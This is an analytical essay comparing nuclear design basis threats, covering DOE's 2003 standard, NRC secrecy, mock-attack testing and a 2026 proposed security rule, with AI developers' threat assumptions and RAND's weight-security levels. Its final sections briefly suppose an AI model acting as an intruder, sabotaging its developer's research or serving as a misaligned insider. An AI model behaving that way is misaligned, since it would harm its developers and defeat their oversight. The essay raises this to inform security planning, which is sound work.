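DOE told its sites that the 2003 DBT took effect immediately, but that they would carry out much of the work in fiscal years 2005 and 2006. Many sites took this to mean that inspectors would judge them against the attacker described in the 1999 DBT until then. DOE had to issue further guidance to correct this misunderstanding, and that guidance was also late. The dates below are from GAO's audit.

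| Step | Original date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postulated Threat | April 2002 | January 2003 |
| Detailed guidance for sites | 22 October 2003 | 30 January 2004 |
| Plans for meeting the new DBT | October 2003 | Approved in February 2004 |
| Full compliance | End of fiscal year 2006 | Likely between fiscal years 2005 and 2008, on the sites' estimates |

GAO concluded that the 2006 deadline was probably unrealistic for some sites. Inspectors had already found at least two with fundamental security problems that would be hard to fix.

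The budgets for fiscal years 2003 and 2004 contained nothing for meeting the new DBT. DOE received extra security money in those years but spent most of it on the higher alert levels. For 2005 it requested $134 million for the new DBT: $90 million for its weapons agency, $18 million for secure transport and $26 million for its clean-up office. DOE officials thought the underlying figures were generally poor, because most sites hadn't yet assessed how their defences would perform against the new attacker.

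The estimates also left out some of the most useful work. An owner with several sites can close a building or move its material somewhere better protected, which may work better than guarding it more heavily. To comply in fiscal year 2006, the clean-up office would have had to close two facilities at one site, gather the excess material into those that remained, and send the most sensitive material elsewhere. Other parts of DOE's budget would have paid for this, so the security budget understated the price of the new DBT. GAO recommended a funded, multiyear plan that included all of these activities.

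GAO wrote that sites that would need several years to be able to counter the new threat should be considered at higher risk under the new DBT than under the old one, even though their defences had not weakened.

### Did DOE follow the threat or the budget?

DOE revised its DBT again in 2004, before the deadline for meeting the 2003 version. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security*, a page tracking DOE's response to the audit, the Secretary of Energy had ordered a review of the DBT, and in April 2004 DOE's security director told Congress that GAO's work had prompted it. The 2004 revision required sites to send detailed plans and quarterly progress reports to the Deputy Secretary. A June 2006 DOE report to Congress still listed sites that were missing their deadlines. DOE changed the DBT again in 2005 and 2007, and moved to a graded protection policy in 2008.

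A changing threat seems to explain DOE's decision to replace the 1999 DBT better than it explains the 2004 review. The September 2001 attacks had suggested that attackers might come in larger groups with more destructive aims. But the intelligence agencies had already described a stronger attacker in January 2003, and that May DOE chose a weaker one for most sites. The 2004 review looks more like a response to criticism of that choice than to something new that terrorists had done.

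The other reading is that DOE revised the standard faster than sites could adapt, then reduced its demands to save money. There is good evidence for the first claim, because DOE changed the standard while sites were still trying to meet the previous one. Repeated changes can waste money if a site builds for one attacker and then has to redesign its defences for another. They can also give managers a reason to wait for the next version before starting expensive work.

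The evidence for a later retreat is weaker. The "funding basis threat" remark shows that officials believed money had limited the 2003 DBT, so money plausibly influenced later versions too. But the move to a graded policy in 2008 doesn't prove it. DOE had introduced a graded approach in its August 2002 draft, long before any site missed the 2006 deadline. Grading can save money, but it can also direct protection to where an attack would do the most harm. Critics would have a stronger case if they could show that DOE had assumed a weaker attacker at a particular site while the intelligence and the material there stayed the same.

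## How can a secret threat assumption be checked?

Critics can rarely prove that an agency has weakened its assumed attacker, because the details they would need are secret. Outsiders have to rely on the few people who are allowed to read those details, and on mock attacks that test plants' defenses against the assumed attacker.

### Who may see what

| Information | Examples | Who may see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
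| Public | The attacker's general attributes in section 73.1 | Anyone |
| Official use only | Details of inspection findings | People who need to know |
| Safeguards Information | Specific details of the DBT, plants' security plans | People who need it for their work and have passed a background check |
| Classified | Intelligence about attackers, some details of the DBT | People who need it for their work and hold a security clearance |

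Safeguards Information isn't classified, but section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act protects it. Anyone who discloses it without permission can face a civil fine, whether or not they work for a licensee, and wilful disclosure can be a crime. People who leak classified intelligence risk prosecution under the espionage laws. Section 147 also requires the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public and national security.

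One report may need several versions. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported to Congress in June 2026 on the 2025 inspections, it sent a public summary and a second document for official use only. The law also provides for a classified version if needed, but the NRC had nothing classified to report that year.

### What secrecy protects and what it can hide

If the NRC announced that plants must be able to stop eight attackers, a group planning an attack would know that it needed at least nine. If the number is secret, the group has to guess, and a cautious one will recruit more people than it needs. A larger group is easier for the police to find, which is also why the NRC's staff thought a very large force unlikely.

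This is a good reason to withhold the number, but a much weaker reason to withhold how officials chose it. GAO wanted the commissioners to adopt general criteria for excluding an attack, partly because the public cannot see the details of their decisions. The public could then judge the reasoning without learning which weapons the commissioners had ruled out.

The main objection to secrecy is that the public cannot usefully comment on a rule when its substance is withheld. The NRC's main changes after public comment, on cyber attack and groups of attackers, were to text that commenters could read. Those who wanted plants to prepare for nineteen attackers did not know what number the NRC had already chosen. Licensees could comment more usefully because the NRC had shared drafts of the restricted guidance with them, which showed what the general wording meant in practice.

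A weak DBT and a strong one can also share the same public text. Brian, of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told a House subcommittee that the DBT reflected "what industry is willing to pay for". She named the weapons she believed the commissioners had removed, and compared the size of the NRC's assumed force with the Department of Energy's. The NRC could not confirm or correct her without revealing part of the DBT, so the public had no good way to tell whether she was right. GAO wrote that secrecy had also made it difficult for the NRC to ease people's concerns about security.

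### The fight over a closed hearing

One possible compromise is to let critics see the evidence in a closed hearing, on condition that they keep it secret. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, one of the groups that challenged the 2007 DBT rule, asked for this in a separate dispute about storing spent fuel at California's Diablo Canyon plant.

That dispute arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions and inform the public. The NRC had refused to consider terrorist attacks in these studies at all, partly because it thought sensitive security questions didn't belong in a public process. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the NRC, accepting that secrecy might change the procedure but holding that the agency still had to do the study and could let the public contribute information.

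The NRC's staff published a new assessment in 2007 that considered "plausible" attacks, chosen with the help of intelligence and law enforcement information. They expected the nearest resident to receive less than 5 rem of radiation, which is the yearly US limit for adults who work with radiation. The staff would not reveal the specific attacks or how much radioactive material they had assumed would escape.

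The group argued that the staff had ignored credible attacks with serious consequences. The NRC refused to hear this argument, saying that a debate about hypothetical attacks would require it to disclose too much protected information. It ordered its staff to produce an index of the withheld documents, which the group could use to challenge whether the NRC could legally withhold them. The group could not read the documents, even in a closed hearing.

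The group went back to the Ninth Circuit and lost. Thomas (2011), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, held that neither the environmental law nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing. He relied on a 1981 Supreme Court decision about a Navy site in Hawaii capable of storing nuclear weapons. Under that decision, an agency may have to weigh environmental effects that it cannot discuss in public. Thomas also accepted the NRC's judgement that sharing the material would be too risky, even under a court-style order forbidding the group to pass it on. He had disagreed with the agency before, dissenting in part when the same court upheld the DBT rule in 2009.

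The NRC may still choose to hold a closed hearing, but critics cannot force it to. They can send the agency information about an attack, but they may not find out whether its staff have already considered it. It is very hard to show that officials missed a credible attack without knowing which attacks they studied.

In some other parts of the country, critics have even less information to examine. CRS reported that the Third Circuit appeals court did not require the NRC to consider terrorism when renewing the licence of New Jersey's Oyster Creek plant. The NRC had also left terrorism out of other recent environmental studies outside the Ninth Circuit.

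### Reviewers who can read the details

GAO's auditors, who could read the restricted details, came much closer to checking the DBT itself. They wrote a classified report and a public one. They still did not see everything, because the NRC had blacked out other agencies' classified text in some documents, and when GAO asked for selected passages, one agency refused.

The NRC also reviewed a draft of the public report and asked GAO to take out Safeguards Information, so the agency under review had some control over what the public could read about it. GAO said the classified version was substantially the same but had more detail about the DBT and plant security. The public version still disclosed that the commissioners had removed two weapons their staff thought plausible. A reviewer can therefore reveal an important disagreement about the attacker without naming the weapons.

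Congress gets a yearly report on how plants performed in security tests and what they did to correct any problems. The report helps Congress oversee the plants, but test results don't show why the NRC chose the attacker used in the tests.

### What inspectors find and the public learns

Inspectors check guards' training, alarms, access controls and computer security, among other things. In its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the NRC counted 162 security inspections in 2025 at power plants and the two fuel plants that handle the most sensitive material. The inspections produced 64 findings, of which 57 were Green, the least serious of the four colour ratings for power plants. Two others led to stronger enforcement action. Computer security accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants.

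Findings fell by 48% from 2024, while inspections fell by only 10%. The NRC attributed much of the decrease to fewer findings in areas such as computer security and access control. But it also cited a change in how it inspects, and since June 2025 its inspectors had normally checked only the minimum number of items. Some of the decrease may therefore be due to less checking rather than better security.

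The public learns much less about individual plants. The NRC says whether a security finding was Green or worse, but for the worse ones it doesn't publish the details or say whether the rating was White, Yellow or Red, which range from low-to-moderate to high significance.

This is still more than the NRC released in the first years after 2001. In 2006, GAO wrote that the agency withheld the results of inspections and mock attacks because they contained Safeguards Information and other sensitive material. The 2005 Energy Policy Act required a yearly unclassified report, and by January 2009 the NRC was announcing whether each inspection had found a violation and roughly how serious it was.

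That month its staff proposed releasing more, but the proposal failed when the commissioners split two to two. According to CRS, critics thought people needed more detail to be confident in plant security, while supporters of the existing policy feared that more detail might help terrorists. Both concerns are reasonable while a weakness remains unfixed. There is less reason to withhold the details once a plant has fixed the weakness, unless other plants share it.

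### The older mock attacks

The NRC's earlier programme of mock attacks, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, tested each plant about once every eight years. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the agency had tested 57 of the country's 68 plants by 1998. At 27 of them (47%), the mock attackers simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that owners had strengthened security before the tests.

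He says the industry was embarrassed and pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the test team, filed a formal dissent, and other staff supported him. After managers refused to change the decision, the dissenters leaked their concerns to the press, and the NRC restored the programme.

This is one of the strongest examples for opponents of secrecy. People inside the agency had the evidence and used the official procedure for disagreement, but they succeeded only after the dispute became public. The account comes from a longstanding critic of the NRC who knew and admired Orrik, so it probably presents the dissenters' side more fully than the managers'.

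The industry's trade association then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik objected that this would rubber-stamp whatever the industry decided it could afford. Lyman believes the NRC would have adopted the plan if the September 2001 attacks had not made weaker testing politically unpopular.

### How the newer exercises work

The NRC relaunched its force-on-force programme in November 2004, just after the deadline for plants to comply with the revised DBT. In 2005, Congress required exercises at least once every three years. The law requires the exercises to simulate the DBT as far as practicable, and it requires the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the results (quoted in King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*).

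In 2025, each inspection in the NRC's programme had two phases. Inspectors first toured the site, studied its defences and used a model of the plant to work through possible attacks. They then designed scenarios to test possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

In the second phase, a mock attack team tried to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to reactor fuel. Guards tried to stop the team, and both sides used simulated weapons. A second group of guards continued to protect the plant from real attacks.

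GAO's auditors watched three of the early inspections and found the programme much improved. Laser equipment, for example, recorded shots more reliably than the participants' own judgement had. They also found several problems:

- Plants knew the inspection date eight to twelve weeks ahead, and the NRC used a similar schedule each time.
- Guards might have picked up clues about the planned attack.
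- Plants supplied the controllers who monitored the participants, and at one site some were volunteers with no security background.
- An exercise stopped when the guards won, so the inner defences might never be tested.

The Nuclear Energy Institute agreed with the last criticism and suggested letting attackers continue until they had challenged each layer. This would test a plant's defences more fully, though it would also expose more faults for the institute's members to fix.

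The exercises could still reveal serious problems and lead to corrections. At one site, GAO thought the guards' ability to defend against the DBT was "at best questionable". The company told GAO that it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and when the NRC tested the site again, it judged the defence adequate.

### Who plays the attackers?

From late 2004, the industry supplied the mock attackers, drawing guards from many plants into one team. It chose the security company Wackenhut to manage the team. GAO reported that Wackenhut also guarded about half the country's nuclear plant sites, so at many plants one company both supplied the guards and managed the team testing them. Brian called this an obvious conflict of interest.

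GAO had questioned the team's independence in 2004, noting that Wackenhut had been accused of cheating in exercises at the Department of Energy. The NRC barred guards from taking part in mock attacks on their home plants, and its annual report for 2012 found that the teams were still credible and well trained. The ban did not remove the company's interest in seeing its customers do well.

*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) calls the mock attackers "NRC-provided", which suggests that the NRC has since taken over supplying them. The commissioners decided in April 2026 that, after the current three-year cycle, the NRC should instead watch each licensee run one exercise. Orrik's old objection could then apply again.

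### The latest results

The NRC planned 36 exercises for its 18 force-on-force inspections in 2025, at 17 power plants and one fuel plant. It cancelled two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. Guards performed effectively in 30 of the remaining 33, or 91%.

Two exercises were ineffective, meaning the guards failed to carry out their protective strategy effectively. One was marginal, because the guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers first simulated the loss of part of it. An exercise can also be indeterminate if something goes wrong and inspectors can't judge the result, but that didn't happen in 2025.

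| Period | What the NRC tested | Unsuccessful defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older programme, to 1998 | 57 plants | 27 plants |
| 2012 | 22 power plants and one fuel plant | A complete target set lost in one exercise |
| 2025 | 17 power plants and one fuel plant | Two ineffective exercises and one marginal |

Plants have improved greatly since 1998, and by more than the numbers alone show, because the assumed attacker became stronger over that time. Even Lyman agrees that the improvement is significant, although he says that about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with none in 2020 or 2024, so his range doesn't fit those two years unless he is counting other outcomes as failures.

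All eight ineffective exercises led to Green findings, which the NRC defines as having very low security significance. So a reader who sees only that a plant had a Green security finding can't tell whether its guards lost a mock attack or the plant had a much smaller problem. The yearly totals are more informative, but they don't name the plants.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is good evidence that a plant's guards can carry out their plan under pressure, but limited evidence of how often they would succeed, because each plant faces so few exercises. If exercises were independent, a plant that would lose one in five attacks by the DBT adversary would still win two in a row 64% of the time, and a single exercise 80% of the time. King recommended keeping two exercises per inspection, partly because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one kind of attack.

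Even if guards passed every test, that would not show that the DBT is right. GAO's auditors wrote that plants' ability to defend themselves against an attack is "essentially limited to how similar such an attack would be to ...". If the commissioners had accepted their staff's proposal in January 2009 to give the assumed attacker more capabilities, some guards who later passed might have failed.

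Testing guards against a fixed threat can also encourage them to rely on its limits. During one inspection, some guards changed position once they had accounted for as many attackers as the DBT allowed, though a real attack could involve more. NRC inspectors raised the problem, and it was one of their reasons for testing the site again.

By 2006 the commissioners had approved an option to test plants against attackers stronger than the DBT. These tests could show how much margin a plant had, and whether its defences would weaken gradually or collapse against a slightly stronger force. But the testing was voluntary and open only to plants that had clearly won their first two exercises, so it would provide little information about plants that were only just meeting the standard.

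Using a stronger mock attacker in the exercises would also not help the NRC learn which attackers exist. Someone has to compare the DBT with the intelligence, as GAO did. Congress requires the exercises every three years but has not set that schedule for the comparison. GAO did its review because the chairman of a House subcommittee asked for one.

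## Can protection be relaxed while the assumed attacker stays the same?

A regulator can change how much protection a plant needs without changing the DBT. In the first section's invented example, a stronger attacker cut the effectiveness of a plant's protection from 0.855 to 0.51, below the required 0.80. The plant would pass again if the regulator lowered the required level to 0.50. It might also pass if the regulator stopped counting some of the damage as failure or exempted this kind of site. AI developers can loosen their own safety policies in the same ways while still assuming the same attacker.

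The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed changing how much confidence it requires, what damage counts and which sites are covered in *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a proposed rule published on 26 June 2026.

### Still a proposal

The rule comes from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The order required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, and Section 5(g) required the agency to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC had nine months to propose its new rules and eighteen to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, listed 23 February 2026 for the security proposal and 23 November 2026 for the final rule.

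The proposal came four months late. Comments closed on 27 July, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, gives 12 January 2027 for the final rule. The NRC has finished some other rules under the order, including one on licensing hearings that it published on 3 November 2026, but it had not published a final security rule by then. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that the NRC dropped some proposals from the hearings rule before finishing it, so the security rule may change too.

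The proposal does not revise section 73.1, which contains both DBTs, except possibly to change "cyber attacks" to "cyberattacks", as it does throughout Part 73. The NRC can change the restricted details separately, so outsiders can confirm only that the public description would stay the same. The NRC also withheld two of the draft guides issued with the proposal, which contain Safeguards Information. It said that most of the changes in them only bring them into line with the new rule.

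The NRC also cites the DBT as a reason to relax the protection of Safeguards Information. At present, people may store and read this information only on standalone computers. Under the proposal, they could view it over a network if the system met federal security standards. The NRC considers the current restrictions inconsistent with the DBT's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors". But the DBT is about attacks on plants, and a foreign intelligence service could steal a security plan without sending anyone there.

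### What would change instead

| Part of the security argument | Present rule for power reactors | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Public DBT in section 73.1 | Same |
| Confidence required | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Outcome to prevent | Significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage | A release exceeding set radiation doses |
| Equipment that matters | Target sets | A further test of which target sets are "achievable" |
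| Armed responders | At least ten | A number that each plant works out |
| Outside police | Support for the plant's own force | Could provide part of the armed response, or all of it with the commissioners' approval |
| Full mock attack for each member of a shift | Every year | Every three years |
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year |

The NRC would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", the phrase it uses for safety, in six sections of its rules. The six sections cover power reactors, weapons-usable material, stored spent fuel, computer systems, staff screening and restricted information. The agency does not regard the new phrase as a lower standard. In October 2016 the commissioners decided that the two phrases were functionally equivalent, and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

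If so, the change would bring the text into line with ten years of practice. But neither phrase is defined by a number, so the claim that they are equivalent is hard to test. Most people would expect "high" to demand more than "reasonable", and a company with a marginal security plan would probably prefer to defend it under "reasonable".

### From core damage to radiation dose

Under the new outcome, a plant's protection would have to prevent any release of radioactive material, from any source, that would expose people to more than the doses already in the NRC's licensing regulations. For conventional plants, section 50.34 of Title 10 sets these at 25 rem, both for someone at the edge of the exclusion area around the reactor for any two hours and for someone at the edge of a wider zone while the whole radioactive cloud passes. A dose of 25 rem is five times the yearly limit for adults who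 work with radiation.

An attack could wreck a reactor's core without exceeding those doses if the containment building held. Something similar happened by accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when part of the core melted but people living nearby received far less than 25 rem. Guards who let attackers cause that much damage would have failed under the present rule but might have succeeded under the proposed one.

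*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a statement from the Union of Concerned Scientists, makes this one of its main objections. Lyman calls it "the height of irresponsibility" to accept attacks with worse results than Three Mile Island, and he is right that the new limit allows such results.

The NRC justifies the change by noting that some new reactors have no conventional core, so "core damage" may not mean anything for them. This is a good argument for giving those reactors a different standard, but a weaker one for replacing the standard at plants that do have cores. The NRC asked commenters whether the change would benefit future plants, since section 73.100 already contains a flexible standard for new reactors.

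The agency also points out, correctly, that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage, but they might comply by preventing less. Owners have a strong commercial reason to protect the core, since losing it could mean losing the plant. But they had the same reason in 2002, when the NRC made its emergency security measures mandatory.

### Which targets count

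The NRC would define target sets by the radiation dose that losing them would cause, instead of by damage to reactor fuel. It would also introduce "achievable" target sets, which meet three conditions:

- The DBT adversary could destroy or disable them.
- Once the attackers can no longer interfere, staff could not limit the damage in time to keep the release within the dose limit.
- Their loss would irreversibly lead to a release above the limit.

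In a hypothetical example, losing two pumps would cause such a release after eight hours. Responders would need two hours to stop the attackers from interfering, and staff would then need three hours to connect a spare pump. The spare would be connected after five hours, before the release, so the two pumps would not be an achievable target set.

A plant's security requirements would depend on the result of this analysis. If it had no achievable target sets, even without relying on staff, alarms or guards, it would be exempt from the rest of the main power reactor security rule, but would still have to follow separate rules on matters such as computer security and access. If it had none only because someone would act, as in the pump example, it could limit its security programme to ensuring those actions happened. A plant with achievable target sets would need the full programme.

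This could reward good design. If a reactor stays safe even after attackers do everything they are assumed to be capable of, a large guard force may add little. But the exemption would depend heavily on the DBT being right. Suppose a revised DBT assumed that attackers could keep responders away from the pumps for six hours. Staff would then finish after nine hours, an hour too late, and the plant would need the full programme.

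A plant with no guards would be in a much worse position after such a revision than one that only had to add more guards. It would have to recruit and train a force, and perhaps build barriers around equipment that its designers never expected anyone to defend. The proposed section on target sets requires plants to consider changes to their equipment, but does not explicitly require them to repeat the analysis when the DBT changes. The NRC could order plants to repeat it, but putting the requirement in the final rule would be simpler.

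### Who would fight the attackers

The NRC would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let each plant work out how many it needs. A fixed number is a crude standard, since a compact reactor may need fewer people than a large older site. But the minimum is also one of the few parts of a plant's defence that the public can know. Each plant would record its new number in its security plan, which is Safeguards Information and therefore withheld from the public.

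Plants could also rely on police or other armed responders from outside. To rely on them entirely, a plant would need the commissioners' approval first. The proposal has several conditions:

- Barriers must delay the attackers long enough for outside responders to stop them.
- A single failure must not leave the plant unable to neutralize the attackers.
- The plant must have other measures ready in case the police are unavailable.
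- It must offer outside responders training and include them in its performance tests.

The delay would be the hardest condition for many plants to meet. If guards can arrive in five minutes and the police need twenty-five, barriers must hold the attackers for another twenty minutes after the alarm. Designers might be able to build this extra delay into a new plant, but adding it to an old one could be expensive.

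Lyman argues that police are poor substitutes for highly trained private guards, because police also handle other emergencies and may lack the resources and training for a terrorist attack. The NRC's training and qualification standards for armed responders would not apply to them. However, including police in the plant's tests would improve on the exercises that GAO reviewed in 2006, which did not directly test the outside response.

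Using police would also weaken the NRC's private-guard test, which rests partly on the legal limits on guards' weapons. Those limits matter much less at a plant that relies on police who can use heavier weapons. The NRC might then be able to justify a stronger assumed attacker, but it has not proposed one.

### Less frequent practice

A guard who now takes part in three full mock attacks over three years would have to take part in only one. Each plant would still hold at least one a year, but with different guards. The NRC would also stop requiring written exams and a minimum of 40 hours of on-the-job training, and would let plants decide how to teach and test the same skills. For fuel plants with the most sensitive material, the NRC would require at most three exercises a year instead of four.

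The NRC argues that plants have mature training programmes, that guards have consistently kept their skills, and that full exercises take the most resources. But the guards kept those skills while practising at the present rate, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would do with a third as many full exercises. New plants have no record, and the NRC asked commenters whether these plants should get the same relief.

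These changes affect the exercises that plants run themselves, which are separate from the NRC's own inspections. But under the commissioners' April 2026 decision, the NRC would eventually rely on the plants' exercises instead of its own, while each guard would take part in fewer of them.

### Spent fuel outside the DBT

Some spent-fuel stores could be released from the requirement to protect against the DBT. They hold used reactor fuel in dry casks, which are robust sealed containers. A store that operates under a reactor's general licence normally has to follow the power reactor rule and protect the fuel against the sabotage DBT, whereas a store with its own specific licence already follows section 73.51, a set of security requirements written for stored fuel.

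The NRC would let two groups of general-licence stores switch to section 73.51:

- stores with a separate protected area outside that of an operating reactor
- stores at a permanently closed reactor, once all the fuel on the site is in dry casks.

Stores inside an operating reactor's protected area would have to stay under the reactor rule. Stores that switched rules would still have to obey any security orders that apply to them and send the NRC a revised security plan.

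The NRC reasons that these sites carry less risk because they have no fuelled reactor to attack and their casks are hard to break open. Two similar stores can also have different duties because of their type of licence, which is odd. Owners now have to request exemptions or alternative measures one by one, so the proposal would partly make an existing practice a general option. The reduction in duties may also be smaller than it sounds, because under the proposed text even a general-licence store that stayed under the reactor rule would not have to interdict and neutralize attackers.

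If the DBT no longer covered these stores and the NRC later assumed a stronger saboteur, the change would not automatically apply to them. Someone at the agency would have to notice that the new attacker threatened dry casks and then issue an order or rewrite section 73.51.

The NRC had already dropped three plans for further rules on nuclear waste in February 2026, as Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports:

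| Abandoned rule | Begun | NRC's reason for stopping, besides new priorities under the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security and material accounting at an underground repository | Proposed in December 2007 in response to September 2001 | The time that had passed |
| Drug, alcohol and fatigue rules for repository staff | Planned from 2008 | None reported |
| More powerful weapons for guards at spent-fuel stores and on shipments | Planned from 2015 | No licensee had expressed interest |

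Dropping these plans removed no existing protection. The first two concerned a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada that has never opened. The third would have made more sites eligible for better weapons, and the NRC can still allow those weapons by order or licence condition. But the first plan had been pending for more than eighteen years, and if a repository does go ahead, the NRC will have to start again on security improvements it thought necessary after 2001.

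### Stricter protection for some fuel

The proposal would tighten security for Category II material, which includes some high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). The present rules date from 1979, and studies after September 2001 found weaknesses that these rules did not address. At the time, only research and other non-power reactors were licensed to hold such material, and the NRC dealt with those sites individually rather than developing extra measures for the whole category.

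The gap matters more now that companies want to use HALEU in new power reactors. Under the proposal, sites would have to detect a theft promptly, delay anyone trying to take material in bulk, analyse their own weak points, and have measures in place for equipment failures and bad weather. The NRC could add or remove requirements according to the risk at each site. Existing holders have approved plans that meet the new objectives, so they would not have to redo their analysis.

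UCS welcomes this part because HALEU could be useful to thieves for making a nuclear weapon. It shows that protection can also become stricter while the published description of the attacker stays the same. The NRC identifies only one change as a backfit, a related one for material kept outside the protected area at some power reactors, and justifies it as necessary for adequate protection.

### Would plants really be less secure?

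In the press release *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Nuclear Regulatory Commission Chairman Ho Nieh said that the rules "have reflected the threats and technologies of the past". The proposed changes support his claim about technology. For example, they would replace a fixed level of outdoor lighting with a requirement to detect intruders, since modern cameras may not need the light. His claim about threats is harder to reconcile with the proposal, which leaves the DBT in section 73.1 unchanged. If the NRC thinks the assumed attacker is out of date, it should revise the DBT and explain what has changed.

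The NRC's strongest argument is that plants complying with the present rule would not have to change anything. Those that kept the full programme would still have to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize the DBT adversary. Whether existing plants became less secure once the rule took effect would therefore depend on which options their owners chose.

Lyman thinks owners would use the rule to sharply cut their security spending. The NRC estimates that the rule would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years. The lower figure uses a discount rate of 7% a year and the higher one 3%, because a higher rate gives less weight to later savings. Almost all the savings would go to the industry, with only $3.4 million to $6.7 million going to the NRC.

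These totals include much besides guards. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) calls the 253-page proposal an "omnibus", with subjects ranging from random drug tests to spent-fuel storage. The estimated savings are $45.2 million to $51.8 million a year, or less than $1 million for each of the 56 organisations that the NRC expects to report or keep records under its physical protection rules. By comparison, the industry forecast in 2003 that the violent insider requirement alone would cost $5 million a year per site. The NRC therefore either expects few plants to make deep cuts to their guard forces or has left such cuts out of its estimate.

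The risk depends more on how well the NRC can check the plants that make cuts. It can easily count ten responders, but judging whether six are enough at a particular site takes skill and time. It would review a new plant's choices before approving its security plan. At existing plants, it would generally check changes after the owner made them, through inspections that now normally cover only the minimum number of items.

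The NRC is also losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff turnover and quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell calling those who left "the very senior, most experienced folks". UCS adds that the agency has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which was formed after September 2001. Neither source shows how many of the people who judge security plans have left, but keeping them matters more under a rule that relies more on judgement.

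## What do AI developers assume about attackers?

AI companies choose for themselves which attackers to prepare for. They publish their choices in voluntary safety policies, which match a model's protection to its dangerous abilities. These policies are the closest thing AI has to a design basis threat, but companies can rewrite them without asking a regulator.

A policy may depend on three kinds of threat premise:

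- who might steal the model weights
- who might misuse a model that the developer has made available
- whether the model itself might act as an intruder, for example by breaking into computers or sabotaging its developer's research.

Theft of the weights and misuse of the model need separate defences. Securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from asking the model to help make a weapon. But someone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards against misuse, so a safety case about misuse may also fail if the premise about theft is false.

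### Five classes of thief

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, set out five classes of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights*, with a security level to match each.

| Attacker class | Typical examples | Matching level | What a system at that level should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | "Likely thwart" amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | SL2 | Likely thwart most such attacks |
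| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Likely thwart them |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 | Likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | SL5 | "Plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them |

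OC stands for operational capacity. The classes describe operations, not organisations, so a skilled group can fall into a lower class when it makes a casual attack than when it makes a determined one.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. It rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, and generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if a method scored 1 for the first three classes and 3 for the fourth, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for one or both of the top two.

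The promised result is weaker at the higher security levels, and the experts agreed less about them. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. For the strongest attackers, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that has implemented every SL4 measure therefore has less reason to be confident against the attackers that level is meant to stop than a company that has implemented every SL2 measure has against the attackers SL2 is meant to stop.

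The ratings date from 2024, and RAND warned that they might change substantially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. If criminals could use a method that once required a state, the defence against it would belong at SL3 instead of SL4. A company that had followed the 2024 list for SL3 would then no longer meet SL3, even if its security had stayed the same.

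RAND didn't tell companies which level to choose. Its classes are closer to a threat assessment than to a DBT, since a developer still has to decide which attackers it will take responsibility for stopping.

### Work on the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, who led that work, later proposed a national programme to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a task force that has brought together more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders.

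The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published on 8 May 2026, assumes an attacker with extensive resources, state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

The standard's *Threat model* also covers more than RAND did, which dealt only with theft or copying of the weights. Its assets include research, software, and the model's inputs and outputs, and its aims include preventing tampering and keeping systems available. It treats a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider. The standard's first revision has no measures specifically for that insider, although many defences against states should also help.

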